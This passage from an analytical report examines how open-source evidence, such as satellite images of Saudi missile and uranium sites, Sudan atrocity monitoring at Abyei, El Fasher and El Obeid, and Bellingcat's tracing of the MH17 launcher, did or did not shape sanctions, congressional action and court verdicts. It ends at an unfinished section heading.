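The images were more clearly useful the next day, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo testified in public. Senators could not discuss the briefing, but Tom Udall, who had attended it, could cite the *Post* when he asked what the government was doing to stop foreign sales of missile technology to Saudi Arabia. Pompeo replied that most countries building missiles were reacting to Iran and "doing what they need to do to create a deterrence tool." He also suggested that it would be better for the United States than China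 to be involved in such sales. Evidence of Chinese help could therefore be used to argue for selling the Saudis more weapons technology as easily as for punishing them.

Saudi Arabia had begun producing solid-fuel missiles by late 2021. Making them leaves explosive scraps, which workers often burn in an open pit. Lewis and Schmerler (2021), in *Saudi Arabia Producing Ballistic Missiles*, reported that satellite images showed such a burn at the site between 26 October and 2 November. They took the finding to a CNN reporter, who persuaded three sources to describe a classified assessment that Saudi Arabia was now making missiles with Chinese help. The open-source work thus prompted the leak. Lewis and Schmerler argue that most US officials would probably never have seen this information otherwise, and that those who had seen it could ignore it more easily while it stayed off television.

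### The 2020 uranium reports

The best-known report about Saudi uranium came from officials. In 2020, newspapers cited "Western officials" who said China had helped Saudi Arabia build a mill for turning uranium ore into yellowcake, a concentrate that other plants can convert into gas for enrichment. Saudi Arabia denied it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). This was closer to official disclosure than to open-source exposure, although unnamed officials leaked the story and no government formally released the intelligence. Other press reports described a possible undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah, on which the Saudis declined to comment.

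The report of a uranium mill was also weaker evidence than the missile images. Saudi Arabia may legally mill uranium if it declares the plant to the IAEA, and the Arms Control Association (2026) finds no evidence that the country has broken its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six years later, an unclassified US government assessment still recorded only Saudi Arabia's denial about the mill and its refusal to comment on al-Uyaynah.

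### What Congress passed

Congress could best apply pressure through nuclear exports. Before American companies can sell reactors to another country, the two governments need a "123 agreement," named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. An ordinary 123 agreement takes effect after Congress has had 90 days in session to review it, unless both chambers pass a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep an agreement alive with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

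Some members introduced bills that would have reversed this rule for Saudi Arabia by requiring Congress to approve any agreement before it took effect. Senators Marco Rubio and Edward Markey also wanted Saudi Arabia to give up uranium enrichment and adopt the Additional Protocol, a stricter IAEA arrangement that lets inspectors follow up on suspected undeclared sites, but their bill failed. In 2026 Rubio, by then secretary of state, co-wrote the memorandum to the president on an agreement that included neither condition.

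| Measure | Outcome | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bills to require stricter terms or a vote of approval | Never passed | Nobody |
| Limits on Export-Import Bank support for nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia | In force for fiscal years 2020 to 2025 | The bank |
| Additional Protocol condition in the 2020 defense act | Became law | The president, who can waive it by reporting to Congress |
| Resolutions to block the 2026 agreement | Awaiting votes in early December 2026 | Nobody so far |

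The limits on the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, probably blocked very little, because companies could not have sold reactors in those years without a 123 agreement anyway. The condition in the defense act was also weak, since it forced the Trump administration to explain its decision but did not stop it. *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* (Davenport, 2026) describes the report that the administration sent to Congress to get around the condition.

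Exposure was probably not the main reason for either law. Congress passed both after the missile images appeared but before the uranium reports, and neither law dealt with missiles. The US government had sought similar nuclear terms for years. Many members of Congress were also angry with Saudi Arabia over its bombing of Yemen and Saudi agents' murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018.

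### What Saudi Arabia changed

Saudi Arabia accepted fuller IAEA inspections in 2024 by giving up its small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual safeguards procedures for countries with very little nuclear material. Its safeguards agreement with the agency had operated under that protocol since 2009.

The press reports may have made the old arrangement more embarrassing, but Saudi Arabia had other reasons to drop it. The IAEA had repeatedly asked it to do so. The arrangement was meant for countries with almost no nuclear material, and it no longer fits a country with working reactors. An Argentine company had built a research reactor in the kingdom, though the reactor still has no fuel, and the government was planning two large power reactors. The Saudis also wanted a nuclear agreement with Washington, and US law requires partners without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards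 on all their nuclear activities. American leverage may have helped, but it came from the reactors on offer and did not depend on anyone exposing a site.

Fuller safeguards also left the 2020 allegations largely unresolved. Ordinary inspections apply only where there is nuclear material, and uranium ore does not count as nuclear material. The Additional Protocol would let inspectors visit uranium mines and investigate undeclared sites, but Saudi Arabia still refuses to adopt it.

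The missile program did not visibly slow down. The factory went from construction to production in the three years after analysts found it. In *Saudis Begin Making Ballistic Missiles With Chinese Help*, Malsin and Said (December 2021) cited Saudi advisers and officials familiar with US intelligence who said the kingdom was making its own missiles. The Arms Control Association wrote in 2026 that Saudi Arabia still appeared to be expanding its missile capabilities.

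### The 2026 nuclear agreement

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year nuclear agreement in July 2026, and Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. The agreement could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium if both governments agree after a two-year joint study. Any plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent, enough for ordinary reactor fuel, and that limit could rise to 20 percent after a further study. The United States has never given enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

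The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol, which is in force in 51 of the 53 countries that have 123 agreements with the United States, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Instead, Saudi Arabia must allow IAEA inspections at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites involved in its cooperation with the United States. These inspections would apparently not cover a uranium mill that the Saudis ran on their own, or an undeclared site. The administration mentions both 2020 allegations in its assessment, so officials knew about them when they sent Congress these terms, even though the new inspections could not settle them.

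By mid-September, House Democrats had introduced a resolution to block the agreement, and Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley introduced one in the Senate on 15 October. On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote within days. According to Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), however, the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states, expected the agreement to take effect later in December. Trump has said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognized Israel, but the text contains no such condition.

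### Did Congress have leverage?

The best evidence that Congress had leverage is that the agreement took more than a decade to negotiate. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office found that disagreements over inspections and enrichment had prevented significant progress. A president who dropped the conditions on either could expect opposition in Congress. The short-notice inspections may be a small concession to critics in Congress, since the administration presented them as a substitute for the Additional Protocol. But the Obama administration had sought an agreement as early as 2012, long before the missile and uranium stories, so exposure did not start this dispute.

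There is stronger evidence that the strategic relationship outweighed pressure from Congress. In the months after the missile story, Trump vetoed a resolution to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. He then declared an emergency to complete $8.1 billion in arms deals with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries without Congress's approval. Democratic presidents have also put strategic interests first at times. In 2023, while trying to arrange Saudi recognition of Israel, the Biden administration reportedly considered an American-run enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia.

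By 2026 the war with Iran had strained relations with Riyadh, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the nuclear agreement would deepen ties while shutting out most foreign competitors. Its supporters often argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the Saudis and require fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association doubts this, because neither country has provided enrichment technology so far, despite working with Saudi Arabia on other nuclear projects.

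The missile factory is some evidence for the supporters' argument, however. The United States had long refused to sell Saudi Arabia ballistic missiles, and the kingdom turned to China. Threatening to withhold American cooperation works poorly if another supplier will provide what the Saudis want. The threat works better for reactors and fighter jets, which the Saudis still want from the United States, but neither Trump nor Biden made those sales depend on closing the missile factory.

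Congress will have another chance to apply pressure from January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Markey and Merkley have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions. Congress would still have to overcome a veto to change the law while Trump is president. But if the agreement takes effect in December 2026 and the enrichment study starts on time, the study will end only weeks before he leaves office, and his successor may have to decide whether Saudi Arabia gets enrichment technology.

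## Watching atrocities by satellite in Sudan

In Sudan, civilian analysts have tried to warn of attacks on civilians early enough for somebody to stop them, which is harder than finding a missile base. They predicted the army's attack on the town of Abyei in 2011 and the massacre in the city of El Fasher in 2025, but both went ahead. In El Fasher's case, as with Saudi Arabia, Western governments that might have acted did not want to offend a Gulf partner. This time it was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which denies backing the attackers.

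### The Satellite Sentinel Project

In December 2010, about two weeks before southern Sudan voted on whether to secede, the actor George Clooney and the activist John Prendergast launched the Satellite Sentinel Project. Its stated mission was to help prevent a return to full-scale war between Sudan and the south by monitoring threats to civilians along the border. Not On Our Watch, a charity founded by Clooney and other actors, paid for the project. The satellite company DigitalGlobe supplied images, researchers at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative analyzed them, and Prendergast's advocacy group, the Enough Project, publicized the results. Amnesty International had earlier watched threatened villages in western Sudan through a project called Eyes on Darfur, but no civilian group had worked as fast as the Satellite Sentinel Project.

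In *While We Watched*, Raymond, Davies and colleagues (2013) describe how their Harvard team worked in 24-hour cycles. They gathered reports from the ground in English, Arabic and other languages, tagged each one with a time and map coordinates, and used clusters of reports to decide where to point the satellites. They searched the images for things an army needs before an attack, such as new fortifications or the heavy trucks that carry tanks. They measured each vehicle and compared it with public lists of the weapons each side owned, but wrote only that an object was "consistent with" a certain type of tank. The project released its reports at about 7 a.m. East African time through news bureaus in the region, hoping to reach people in danger.

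Much of this work was manual. In *Tracking atrocities in Sudan*, a 2023 interview with The Record, Nathaniel Raymond, who built the Harvard team, recalls plotting the ranges of bombers with string on a laminated map. The team learned to check places where aid workers and peacekeepers had been shut out, because forces were probably gathering there. The team also made mistakes, once taking longhorn cattle in a mountain pass for a large body of infantry moving toward a village, until a colleague from a satellite company corrected them.

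The analysts' clearest success at prediction was in Abyei, which both Sudan and the south claimed. Raymond says the team saw the army building roads for tanks and noticed a pattern in the burning of nearby villages. Two to three weeks before the attack, he warned Clooney and the project's other partners, and the project issued an alert. Some people thought the analysts were raising a false alarm. In May 2011 the army attacked from the two directions where it had built up its forces. Images taken afterward showed tank tracks everywhere and a bridge that soldiers had blown up after civilians ran across it.

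A lack of information does not explain why nobody stopped the attack. UN peacekeepers were operating in Abyei at the time, and the US government had better satellites than the project did. The alert may have helped some residents leave in time, but Raymond does not say whether the people who crossed the bridge had heard it.

Raymond and colleagues concluded in 2013 that the evidence did not show that the project had met its aim of changing the consequences that armed groups and policymakers faced. The north and south did not return to full-scale war, but the analysts had no evidence that their reports were the reason. They named several obstacles:

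- Perceived bias. Clooney and Prendergast campaigned against Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, while the analysts were trying to report impartially. Police arrested Clooney at the Sudanese embassy in Washington in March 2012.
- Celebrity. Public attention went mostly to Clooney and the novelty of the satellites, at the expense of what the findings meant for policy.
- Secret intelligence. Policymakers had their own sources, and the analysts could not find out whether these contradicted the project's reports.
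- An unknown threshold. The analysts did not know what evidence, if any, would persuade a government to intervene.
- Limited confirmation. They had few reliable ways to check on the ground what they saw from space.

The analysts were judging their own work, which makes a negative verdict more believable. But they had left the project in June 2012, and in describing the first two obstacles they put much of the blame on their former partners. The later case of El Fasher suggests that those two obstacles were not the most important.

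### Two years of warnings about El Fasher

In April 2023 a civil war began between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Many RSF fighters come from the same communities as the Janjaweed, the militias that carried out mass killings in Darfur 20 years earlier. By then Raymond directed the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale, which the US State Department was funding to support ceasefire talks.

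In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the British Parliament, Raymond (2026) says that in the summer of 2023 the lab concluded the RSF was killing members of the Masalit ethnic group in West Darfur and burning their communities, and that its attacks were moving toward El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. As many as 1.5 million people, mostly from the Fur and Zaghawa groups, had taken refuge in the city and the camps around it. In July the lab judged that the RSF would probably attack them, but not before the dry season, when its pickup trucks could use the roads.

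That month, Raymond privately briefed members of the UN Security Council. When British diplomats asked what could prevent a massacre, he proposed sending a brigade of UN peacekeepers from neighboring South Sudan within four months. He admitted that the Council was unlikely to do it.

In January 2024 the lab stopped taking State Department money so that it could issue warnings independently. Its first independent public report on Sudan, in April, showed that attackers had burned nine farming villages west of El Fasher. The lab concluded that a siege had begun, because the city depended on such villages for food. The siege lasted more than 18 months. By the time the RSF had enclosed the city with an earthen wall, the lab had published nearly 70 reports. It had also briefed British officials privately more than two dozen times since July 2023.

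The lab was right about what would happen but less accurate about when. It considered an assault imminent by November 2023, almost two years before the city fell. British officials later told the lab to wait until it was sure the city was falling, and to say so only once. Officials who cannot respond to every alarm have some reason to ask for this. But Kate Ferguson, who runs the British charity Protection Approaches, told the same committee that the request misunderstood how genocide happens. She argued that preventing genocide means repeatedly delaying attacks so that more people can escape. If she is right, some warnings that look like false alarms may have helped to delay an attack.

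Raymond's best example of a delay came in June 2024, when the Security Council passed Resolution 2736, which called for an end to the siege. He told the International Development Committee that RSF vehicles visibly stopped, and that the lab had received, from a confidential source, messages in which the UAE told the RSF to pause its assault. Tens of thousands of people fled during the pause. He said the RSF resumed its attack once it and the UAE decided that nobody would enforce the resolution (transcript of *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention*, 2026).

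The satellite images support the claim that the vehicles stopped, but only the confidential source explains why. If his account is correct, the prospect of a penalty briefly restrained the RSF's main backer, and the restraint ended when no penalty came, as the cost condition predicts.

### The massacre and the disposal of the dead

The RSF captured El Fasher on 26 October 2025. Its fighters killed people who were fleeing and went from house to house shooting residents. Some fighters posted videos of the killings online, so they evidently did not fear exposure much.

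The Yale lab examined images taken up to 28 November. Sudan Tribune's *Satellite images show 150 sites consistent with mass graves* (2025) reports that the lab found 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains, 52 of them in Daraja Oula, the last neighborhood to fall. Objects had burned at 20 of the sites. Eight large patches of disturbed earth looked like mass graves. Within four weeks, 57 of the clusters had disappeared completely, which the lab took as a sign of a cleanup. Plants were growing over the markets, and nobody was visible at the water points. The RSF has repeatedly denied targeting civilians.

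Estimates of the death toll vary tenfold. The UN human rights office concluded that the RSF had killed at least 6,000 people in the first days. Darfur's governor claimed 27,000 deaths. Raymond says that as many as 60,000 people may have died in October and November, not counting those who starved or died before the city fell. The lab based that figure on sources in the area, UN numbers, Sudanese press reports and the piles visible in satellite images.

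The UN's figure is a minimum for a short period, while Raymond's is an estimate for two months. Satellite images can show a pile of bodies but not how many it contains, so his figure depends heavily on the other sources. Journalists have sometimes left out this uncertainty. For example, Sheera (2026) states as fact in *David Lammy ‘Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre in Sudan’* that more than 60,000 people died. Raymond expects the burning and burial of bodies to make a full count impossible. In February 2026 a UN fact-finding mission said that the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) describes the city a year after its capture as destroyed and largely abandoned.

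### Why the warnings did not lead to action

The Yale lab had overcome some of the obstacles its predecessor faced. It had no celebrity founder running a campaign alongside its reports, and it delivered its findings to officials in person, so it knew they had received them. Perceived bias and distraction may have weakened the earlier project, but the outcome was no better without them.

Britain could do more than most countries because it drafts the Security Council's resolutions on Sudan and has close ties with the UAE. Raymond testified that advanced drones, artillery and mercenaries from the UAE made the RSF's victory possible, and that Britain put its relationship with the UAE ahead of the people of El Fasher. He wanted Britain to declare that a genocidal attack was imminent, name the UAE as the RSF's backer and threaten specific penalties. He said the strongest form of accountability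 would have been a threat to people's shopping and beach trips in Dubai, and that accountability did not have to come from an international court.

He gave an example from May 2024. The lab had used commercial data to follow RSF members' phones, and one phone had traveled from Addis Ababa to Abu Dhabi in four hours, when no commercial flight connected the two cities. He showed this to British officials, who asked him to publish it. He understood that the government was under pressure from the UAE and wanted an outsider to make the accusation. The lab kept the phone data secret, because publishing it might have led the RSF to change phones, leaving the lab unable to predict attacks. Instead, it published evidence about weapons linked to the UAE.

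If Raymond's account is accurate, these officials believed that publishing the information could have an effect that knowing it privately could not. Like an intelligence agency, the lab had to choose between using a source and revealing it. Publishing the evidence about weapons did not lead Britain to confront the UAE publicly.

Others explain the British response differently. ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan*, a 2025 review by Britain's official aid watchdog, found that limited resources led the government to choose the least ambitious approach to preventing atrocities. The government had four plans to choose from, according to Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report*, and one it rejected would have created an international mechanism to protect civilians. Ferguson doubted that money was the reason. She blamed a habit of hesitation in the Foreign Office and the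 lack of any rule requiring ministers to consider a serious warning. She said her own meeting dates matched several of Raymond's, and that his explanation and hers could both be true.

Baroness Chapman, the minister responsible for Africa, told the committee the same afternoon that she would be surprised if it were as simple as Raymond claimed, because about 12 countries were involved in Sudan. She doubted that publicly accusing the UAE would have helped. She argued that a country willing to supply drones to the RSF could easily cut its links with Britain, and Britain would then lose its influence over a ceasefire. She also said she did not think ministers had ever rejected the most ambitious option put to them.

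The next day she told the House of Lords that she had "huge respect" for Raymond but disagreed with his analysis, and that Britain had to be honest about the limits of its power. Alton (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Sudan Is The Genocide Which Dares Not Speak Its Name*.

Chapman's point about limits has some support. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting civilians that the other 14 Security Council members backed. The UN secretary-general had also judged that a protection force was not feasible. Pressure on the UAE was therefore one of the few options left. Nobody knows whether it would have worked, though the pause in June 2024 is the best evidence that it might have.

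Her claim about ministers' choices is harder to accept. ICAI reported in July 2026 that Britain was pursuing more of the options in the 2024 paper than before, so it must have left some of them unused earlier. Chapman became Africa minister only in September 2025 and may not have known about the earlier decision. She offered to correct the record if she was wrong.

Britain's policy did change after the massacre. In ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026), the government reports that it added more than 15 staff to work on Sudan and launched an international coalition to prevent atrocities there, which grew to seven members. Chapman told the Lords that the government was being more active because the killings had been so visible, and she mentioned the perpetrators' own videos. Exposure may have influenced Britain, but videos of a massacre that had already happened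 seem to have had more effect than two years of warnings.

### El Obeid in 2026

The new approach faced a test within months, when the RSF gathered forces in June 2026 around El Obeid, an army-held city in the Kordofan region, east of Darfur. At a Security Council meeting, officials warned that about 500,000 civilians were at risk and that El Obeid could become another El Fasher. According to the United Nations' *Sudan’s El Obeid at Risk of Becoming Another El Fasher* (2026), the United States announced sanctions on eight people and organizations tied to the warring sides' supply and recruitment networks. The United States also suggested extending the UN arms embargo, which covers only Darfur, to the whole country.

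Governments spoke earlier and more clearly than they had over El Fasher, but it was unclear what they would do if the RSF ignored them. Chapman told the committee that Britain had publicly set out consequences at the UN the week before. The next day, a member of the Lords complained that the statements mentioned no consequences, and Chapman agreed that such statements were not enough. In *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)*, Gavin (2026) argued that little had changed because no country able to impose serious penalties on the UAE was willing to do so. In July, the International Criminal Court's deputy prosecutor told the Council, "We cannot say we did not know" (Arab News, *Why fears are growing that Sudan’s El-Obeid could become the next El-Fasher*, 2026).

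El Obeid did not suffer El Fasher's fate. *Sudan's army seizes town in Kordofan, easing pressure on besieged Al Obeid* (Hendawi, 2026) reports that the army captured a nearby town later in July and secured a vital supply route to the city. By late November the army was advancing slowly in the west of the country while the RSF gained ground in the southeast, according to *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026). But the people of El Obeid were still in danger. Amnesty International USA's *Sudan* (2026) documents nine RSF drone strikes in and around the city between June and August, which killed 37 civilians and hit targets including the main market and the power plant.

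The army's victory is the simplest explanation for the difference. The RSF had surrounded El Fasher's defenders and cut off their supplies, but the army kept a route open to El Obeid. The American sanctions probably came too late to weaken the RSF by July. Private pressure on the UAE could have helped. Britain says it raised El Obeid with the Emirati government, but there is no public evidence that the UAE restrained the RSF this time, and the drone strikes continued despite the warnings.

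### When published images could help attackers

An image published to protect people can also help attackers find them. Raymond and colleagues faced this problem in 2011, as they moved from documenting attacks to predicting them. Armed groups could read the published reports too, often within about a day of the satellite's pass. In his 2023 interview, Raymond said the lab had to let perpetrators know they were being watched without giving them an intelligence advantage.

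The risk of publishing a satellite image depends mostly on its timing and detail. An air force can use a picture of a bombed street to check whether it hit its target, and a picture of a crowded road can show where people are fleeing. El Obeid has one road in and one road out, according to Raymond. A fresh image of the road out would help aid agencies prepare for refugees, but it could also help a drone operator. Publishing the image a month later would make it much less useful to the attacker, but too late to serve as a warning.

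In November 2026 the lab reported that the army had bombarded El Nahud, a city in West Kordofan, and had hit buildings in residential areas where many civilians remained. The lab normally publishes detailed images to support its findings, but this time it withheld the exact locations and the pictures of damage out of concern for civilians' safety, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026).

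The decision was probably sensible, since the army was approaching the city and might have used the information. But it meant readers could not check the finding and had to trust the lab. Only an analyst with a long record of accurate reports can ask for that kind of trust, and only occasionally.

### Evidence for trials and sanctions

The images of El Fasher may be most valuable in court. An investigator who reached the city a month after it fell would have found no surface trace of 57 of the clusters, but the archived images record where they were and roughly when they disappeared. The lab also matched an RSF video of fighters executing ten detainees to an earthen bank north of the city. A satellite image from the same day shows a pile of bodies in the same position, which helps establish where and when the killings took place.

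The lab gave its report to the International Criminal Court and the UN. Prosecutors would still need other evidence to show who ordered the killings, because piles of bodies and videos of gunmen don't reveal the chain of command. The court's jurisdiction in Sudan is limited to Darfur, so it covers the massacre in El Fasher but not the drone strikes on El Obeid.

Sanctions are faster. Britain announced sanctions on four senior RSF figures on 12 December 2025, less than seven weeks after El Fasher fell, according to Parallel Parliament's *Darfur* (2026). The lab's images strengthened the public case for such measures, though the fighters' own videos and survivors' accounts might have been enough without them. Raymond argues that Britain could also have sanctioned UAE officials, which might have disrupted weapons supplies before the massacre. The sanctions on RSF leaders did not visibly restrain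 the group, which was bombing El Obeid six months later.

Supporters of trials hope to deter future killers. Matthew Smith, who runs the human rights group Fortify Rights, told the committee that defectors from Myanmar's army had described how its leaders think, and that the army keeps bombing civilians because it believes it can get away with it. That suggests a real risk of prison could change its behavior, but by his account no member of that army has yet faced international justice. Sudan's commanders could reasonably expect to escape punishment too, even under satellite surveillance.

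## The MH17 shootdown and the path from online evidence to courts

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. The plane was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur over an area where the Ukrainian army was fighting Russian-backed separatists of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic (DPR). In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder, partly on the basis of photos and videos that bystanders had posted online. But Russia has not handed over any of the three and still denies involvement.

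### Tracing the launcher

The missile came from a Buk, an anti-aircraft system whose launcher is a large tracked vehicle that carries up to four missiles and is hard to move through towns unnoticed. According to Bellingcat (2016), Ukrainians publicly discussed a Buk launcher's slow progress for six hours before the crash. Photos and videos of it also appeared online, and Bellingcat, whose website was two days old when the plane came down, began working out where they were taken.

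Analysts geolocated each image, then had to show that the images came from a single journey. According to the Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat*, most of them showed the launcher on a red low-loader trailer behind a white Volvo truck with blue stripes and a telephone number on its side. The truck had traveled east from Donetsk through Zuhres and Torez to Snizhne.

Shadows were used to date the Cameroon video. Here the analysts already had a likely date, so they used shadows to estimate the hour. An old or mislabeled photo would probably have put the truck in the wrong town at the wrong time.

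The launcher came off the trailer in Snizhne about three hours before the crash and drove south on its own tracks. A video from Luhansk, nearer the Russian border, later showed it with one missile missing.

Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk*, published on 8 November 2014, traced the launcher back to Russia. People there had filmed a military convoy heading toward the Ukrainian border in late June. One of its launchers had a three-digit number that began with 3 and ended with 2, which left at most ten possibilities. Bellingcat compared the marks and damage on this launcher with those on the one in Ukraine and concluded that the two were the same vehicle. The convoy came from the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade in Kursk, according to a summary of the report republished by StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site. The Moscow Times reported that Bellingcat later matched more surface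 features to a vehicle of the Kursk unit and identified it as number 332.

These images could not show who was inside the launcher or who had ordered the crew to fire.

### How investigators turned leads into proof

The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran the criminal investigation as a Joint Investigation Team (JIT). Online images of the launcher gave the team its first concrete leads, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020). The team named the 53rd Brigade in May 2018, three and a half years after Bellingcat did.

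The truck shows how much more work prosecutors had to do. On 24 July 2014 the French magazine *Paris Match* published a picture of the truck carrying the launcher. Investigators used the telephone number on its side to find the company that owned it. In early August the owner told them that armed DPR fighters had taken over his premises on 8 July. He gave investigators the truck's registration papers and a certificate of the takeover, signed by a fighter who called himself "Batya." Ukraine arrested Batya in December 2015, and he too described the takeover. Investigators then checked both men's accounts against their phone records.

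The magazine's picture was a frame from a video, which the team obtained in 2015. The file contained a date, a time and GPS coordinates. Investigators compared the scene with Google Street View, an expert from the Dutch weather service examined the shadows, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute found no signs of manipulation. An open-source analyst could have done some of this work, but could not have questioned Batya in custody or obtained his phone records.

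In September 2018 Russian officials claimed the video was a forgery. They drew lines along the truck and launcher and argued that the lines would meet at a single point if the scene were real. The forensic institute replied that this test works only for lines known to be parallel, and a launcher can sit at an angle on its trailer. The camera was also in a moving car and recorded each frame line by line, which bends moving objects. Several of the institute's experts tried the test, and each got a different meeting point.

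Witness accounts also needed checking, especially after the pictures became famous. A Dutch magistrate asked whether anonymous witnesses had seen events themselves or heard about them from others. Phone data showed that one witness had not been at the launcher they described, so the magistrate rejected that part of the account.

The difference in standards was clear on 19 June 2019, when the JIT named four suspects and Bellingcat published its own list of 12 people it said were involved, according to DutchNews.nl (2019).

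### What the Dutch court relied on

On 17 November 2022, the District Court of The Hague sentenced Igor Girkin, Sergei Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko to life in prison in their absence and acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov (*Life imprisonment for causing Flight MH17 to crash*, 2022). The court had no doubt that the missile had come from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory.

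| Evidence | What it helped to establish | Could outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos of the launcher | Its route to the area and its return with a missile missing | Often, since people had posted many of them online |
| Photos of a smoke trail | The direction of the launch | Partly |
| Satellite images of the field | A dark patch and wide vehicle tracks that appeared between 16 and 21 July | Probably, by buying images |
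| Intercepted calls and phone mast data | Who arranged and escorted the launcher | No, apart from recordings that officials released |
| A protected witness, a former DPR fighter | The launch itself | No |
| Missile fragments from the wreckage and a crew member's body | The type of weapon | No |

The court combined private and online evidence of the smoke trail. A resident of Torez had photographed it from a balcony, and investigators questioned the resident and examined the camera and memory card. Two more photos, taken in Snizhne by an unidentified photographer, appeared online. Each set of photos gave only a direction, but the two directions crossed slightly west of Pervomaiskyi. The court accepted the anonymous photos after experts had examined them and the photographer's position had been confirmed from the landscape.

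The images were much less useful for deciding who was guilty. The court relied heavily on intercepted calls for that, according to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022). Dubinskiy had arranged for the launcher to come and directed its transport, and Kharchenko had organized its escort and guards. Girkin commanded the DPR's forces and helped get the launcher out of sight afterward. Pulatov had seen the launcher in Snizhne, but the court found no evidence that he had helped use it.

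The court could not establish what the crew did or who told them to fire, though it thought they had mistaken the airliner for a military plane. The Public Prosecution Service (2021) never received an answer from Russia about where the launcher numbered 3x2 had been that day. In February 2023 the JIT stopped investigating because it had exhausted its leads and could not prosecute new suspects for the time being, according to its *MH17 Rapport* (2023).

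Bellingcat's best-known finding, which matched the launcher to the Russian brigade, therefore did not lead to a trial of anyone in that brigade. The court found that DPR fighters had brought the launcher from Russia, but its press summary mentions neither the brigade nor Bellingcat.

### Standards for online evidence

The court thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so many kinds of evidence so quickly without leaving a trace. If a forger had a one-in-ten chance of getting any single fake past the experts, the chance of getting five unrelated fakes past them would be one in 100,000. But this calculation fails if the same people supplied all five and could make them match. Pulatov's lawyers made a similar objection, pointing out that much of the evidence had come from or through Ukraine's security service, which was on one side of the war.

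Investigators compared Ukrainian phone records with foreign companies' records of the same international calls, and Dutch specialists measured the phone network themselves. The online images came from many different people, so they were a useful check on material from the security service.

The court also required experts to show how they had reached their conclusions. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, argued that the missile had come from near Zaroshchenske, a different village. The court gave its findings no weight, despite its engineers' knowledge of the weapon, because Dutch and Belgian experts could not reproduce their calculations. An open-source analyst who publishes images, locations and reasoning comes closer to meeting this standard than an expert who gives only conclusions. The standard may be harder to meet when analysts withhold details to protect civilians,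 as the Yale lab did in Sudan.

Publicity can also conflict with a fair trial. Van Oosten and Moerdijk (2023) note in *The MH17-judgment* that the court paid extensive attention to prosecutors' dealings with the press. In May 2022, before the verdict, prosecutors had published material from the case file in a web application that left out the defense's objections. The court called this unnecessary and in "blatant disregard" of one of its decisions. It found that the trial had still been fair, partly because the judges had ignored the publicity. The Netherlands does not use juries, which would be harder to shield from a famous investigation.

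### Could the findings have caused the 2014 sanctions?

The United States and the European Union (EU) imposed much heavier sanctions on Russia just after the downing of MH17, but the dates do not support crediting open-source analysts with them.

| Date | Sanctions | Findings about MH17 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2014 | The US restricts large Russian banks and energy firms and blocks arms makers, including Almaz-Antey | None, because the attack is a day away |
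| 20 July 2014 | | US Secretary of State John Kerry blames separatists with Russian weapons, citing US intelligence and social media |
| 29–31 July 2014 | The EU limits state banks' borrowing, arms trade and sales of oil technology; the US adds more banks | Bellingcat has located some images but has not matched the launcher to a Russian unit |
| 8 November 2014 | | Bellingcat publishes its first full report |
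| 28 September 2016 | | The JIT says the launcher came from Russia |
| 24 May 2018 | | The JIT names the 53rd Brigade |

Bellingcat's report came three months after the EU adopted its main sanctions, so it cannot have caused them. On 16 July, the day before the crash, the United States blocked Almaz-Antey, and EU leaders agreed to expand their sanctions because of Russia's support for the separatists.

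However, the raw images might have contributed. Three days after the crash, Kerry cited social media, including a video of a launcher with a missing missile. Citing public videos let him keep more intelligence secret. Bellingcat's early posts may have helped show that some of the images were genuine.

But governments had other reasons to blame the separatists. The wreckage had fallen in territory they held, and Ukraine had released intercepted calls within hours. Separatist social media accounts had at first claimed that separatists had shot down a Ukrainian transport plane. The deaths of so many Europeans also made it harder for reluctant EU governments to resist heavy sanctions. The attack therefore explains the sanctions much better than any analysis of it does.

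Later findings also did little to keep the sanctions in place. In March 2015 EU leaders tied the economic sanctions to the Minsk agreements, which were meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Whether Russia admitted or denied its role in the attack therefore did not affect how long those sanctions lasted.

### Rulings against Russia and claims for compensation

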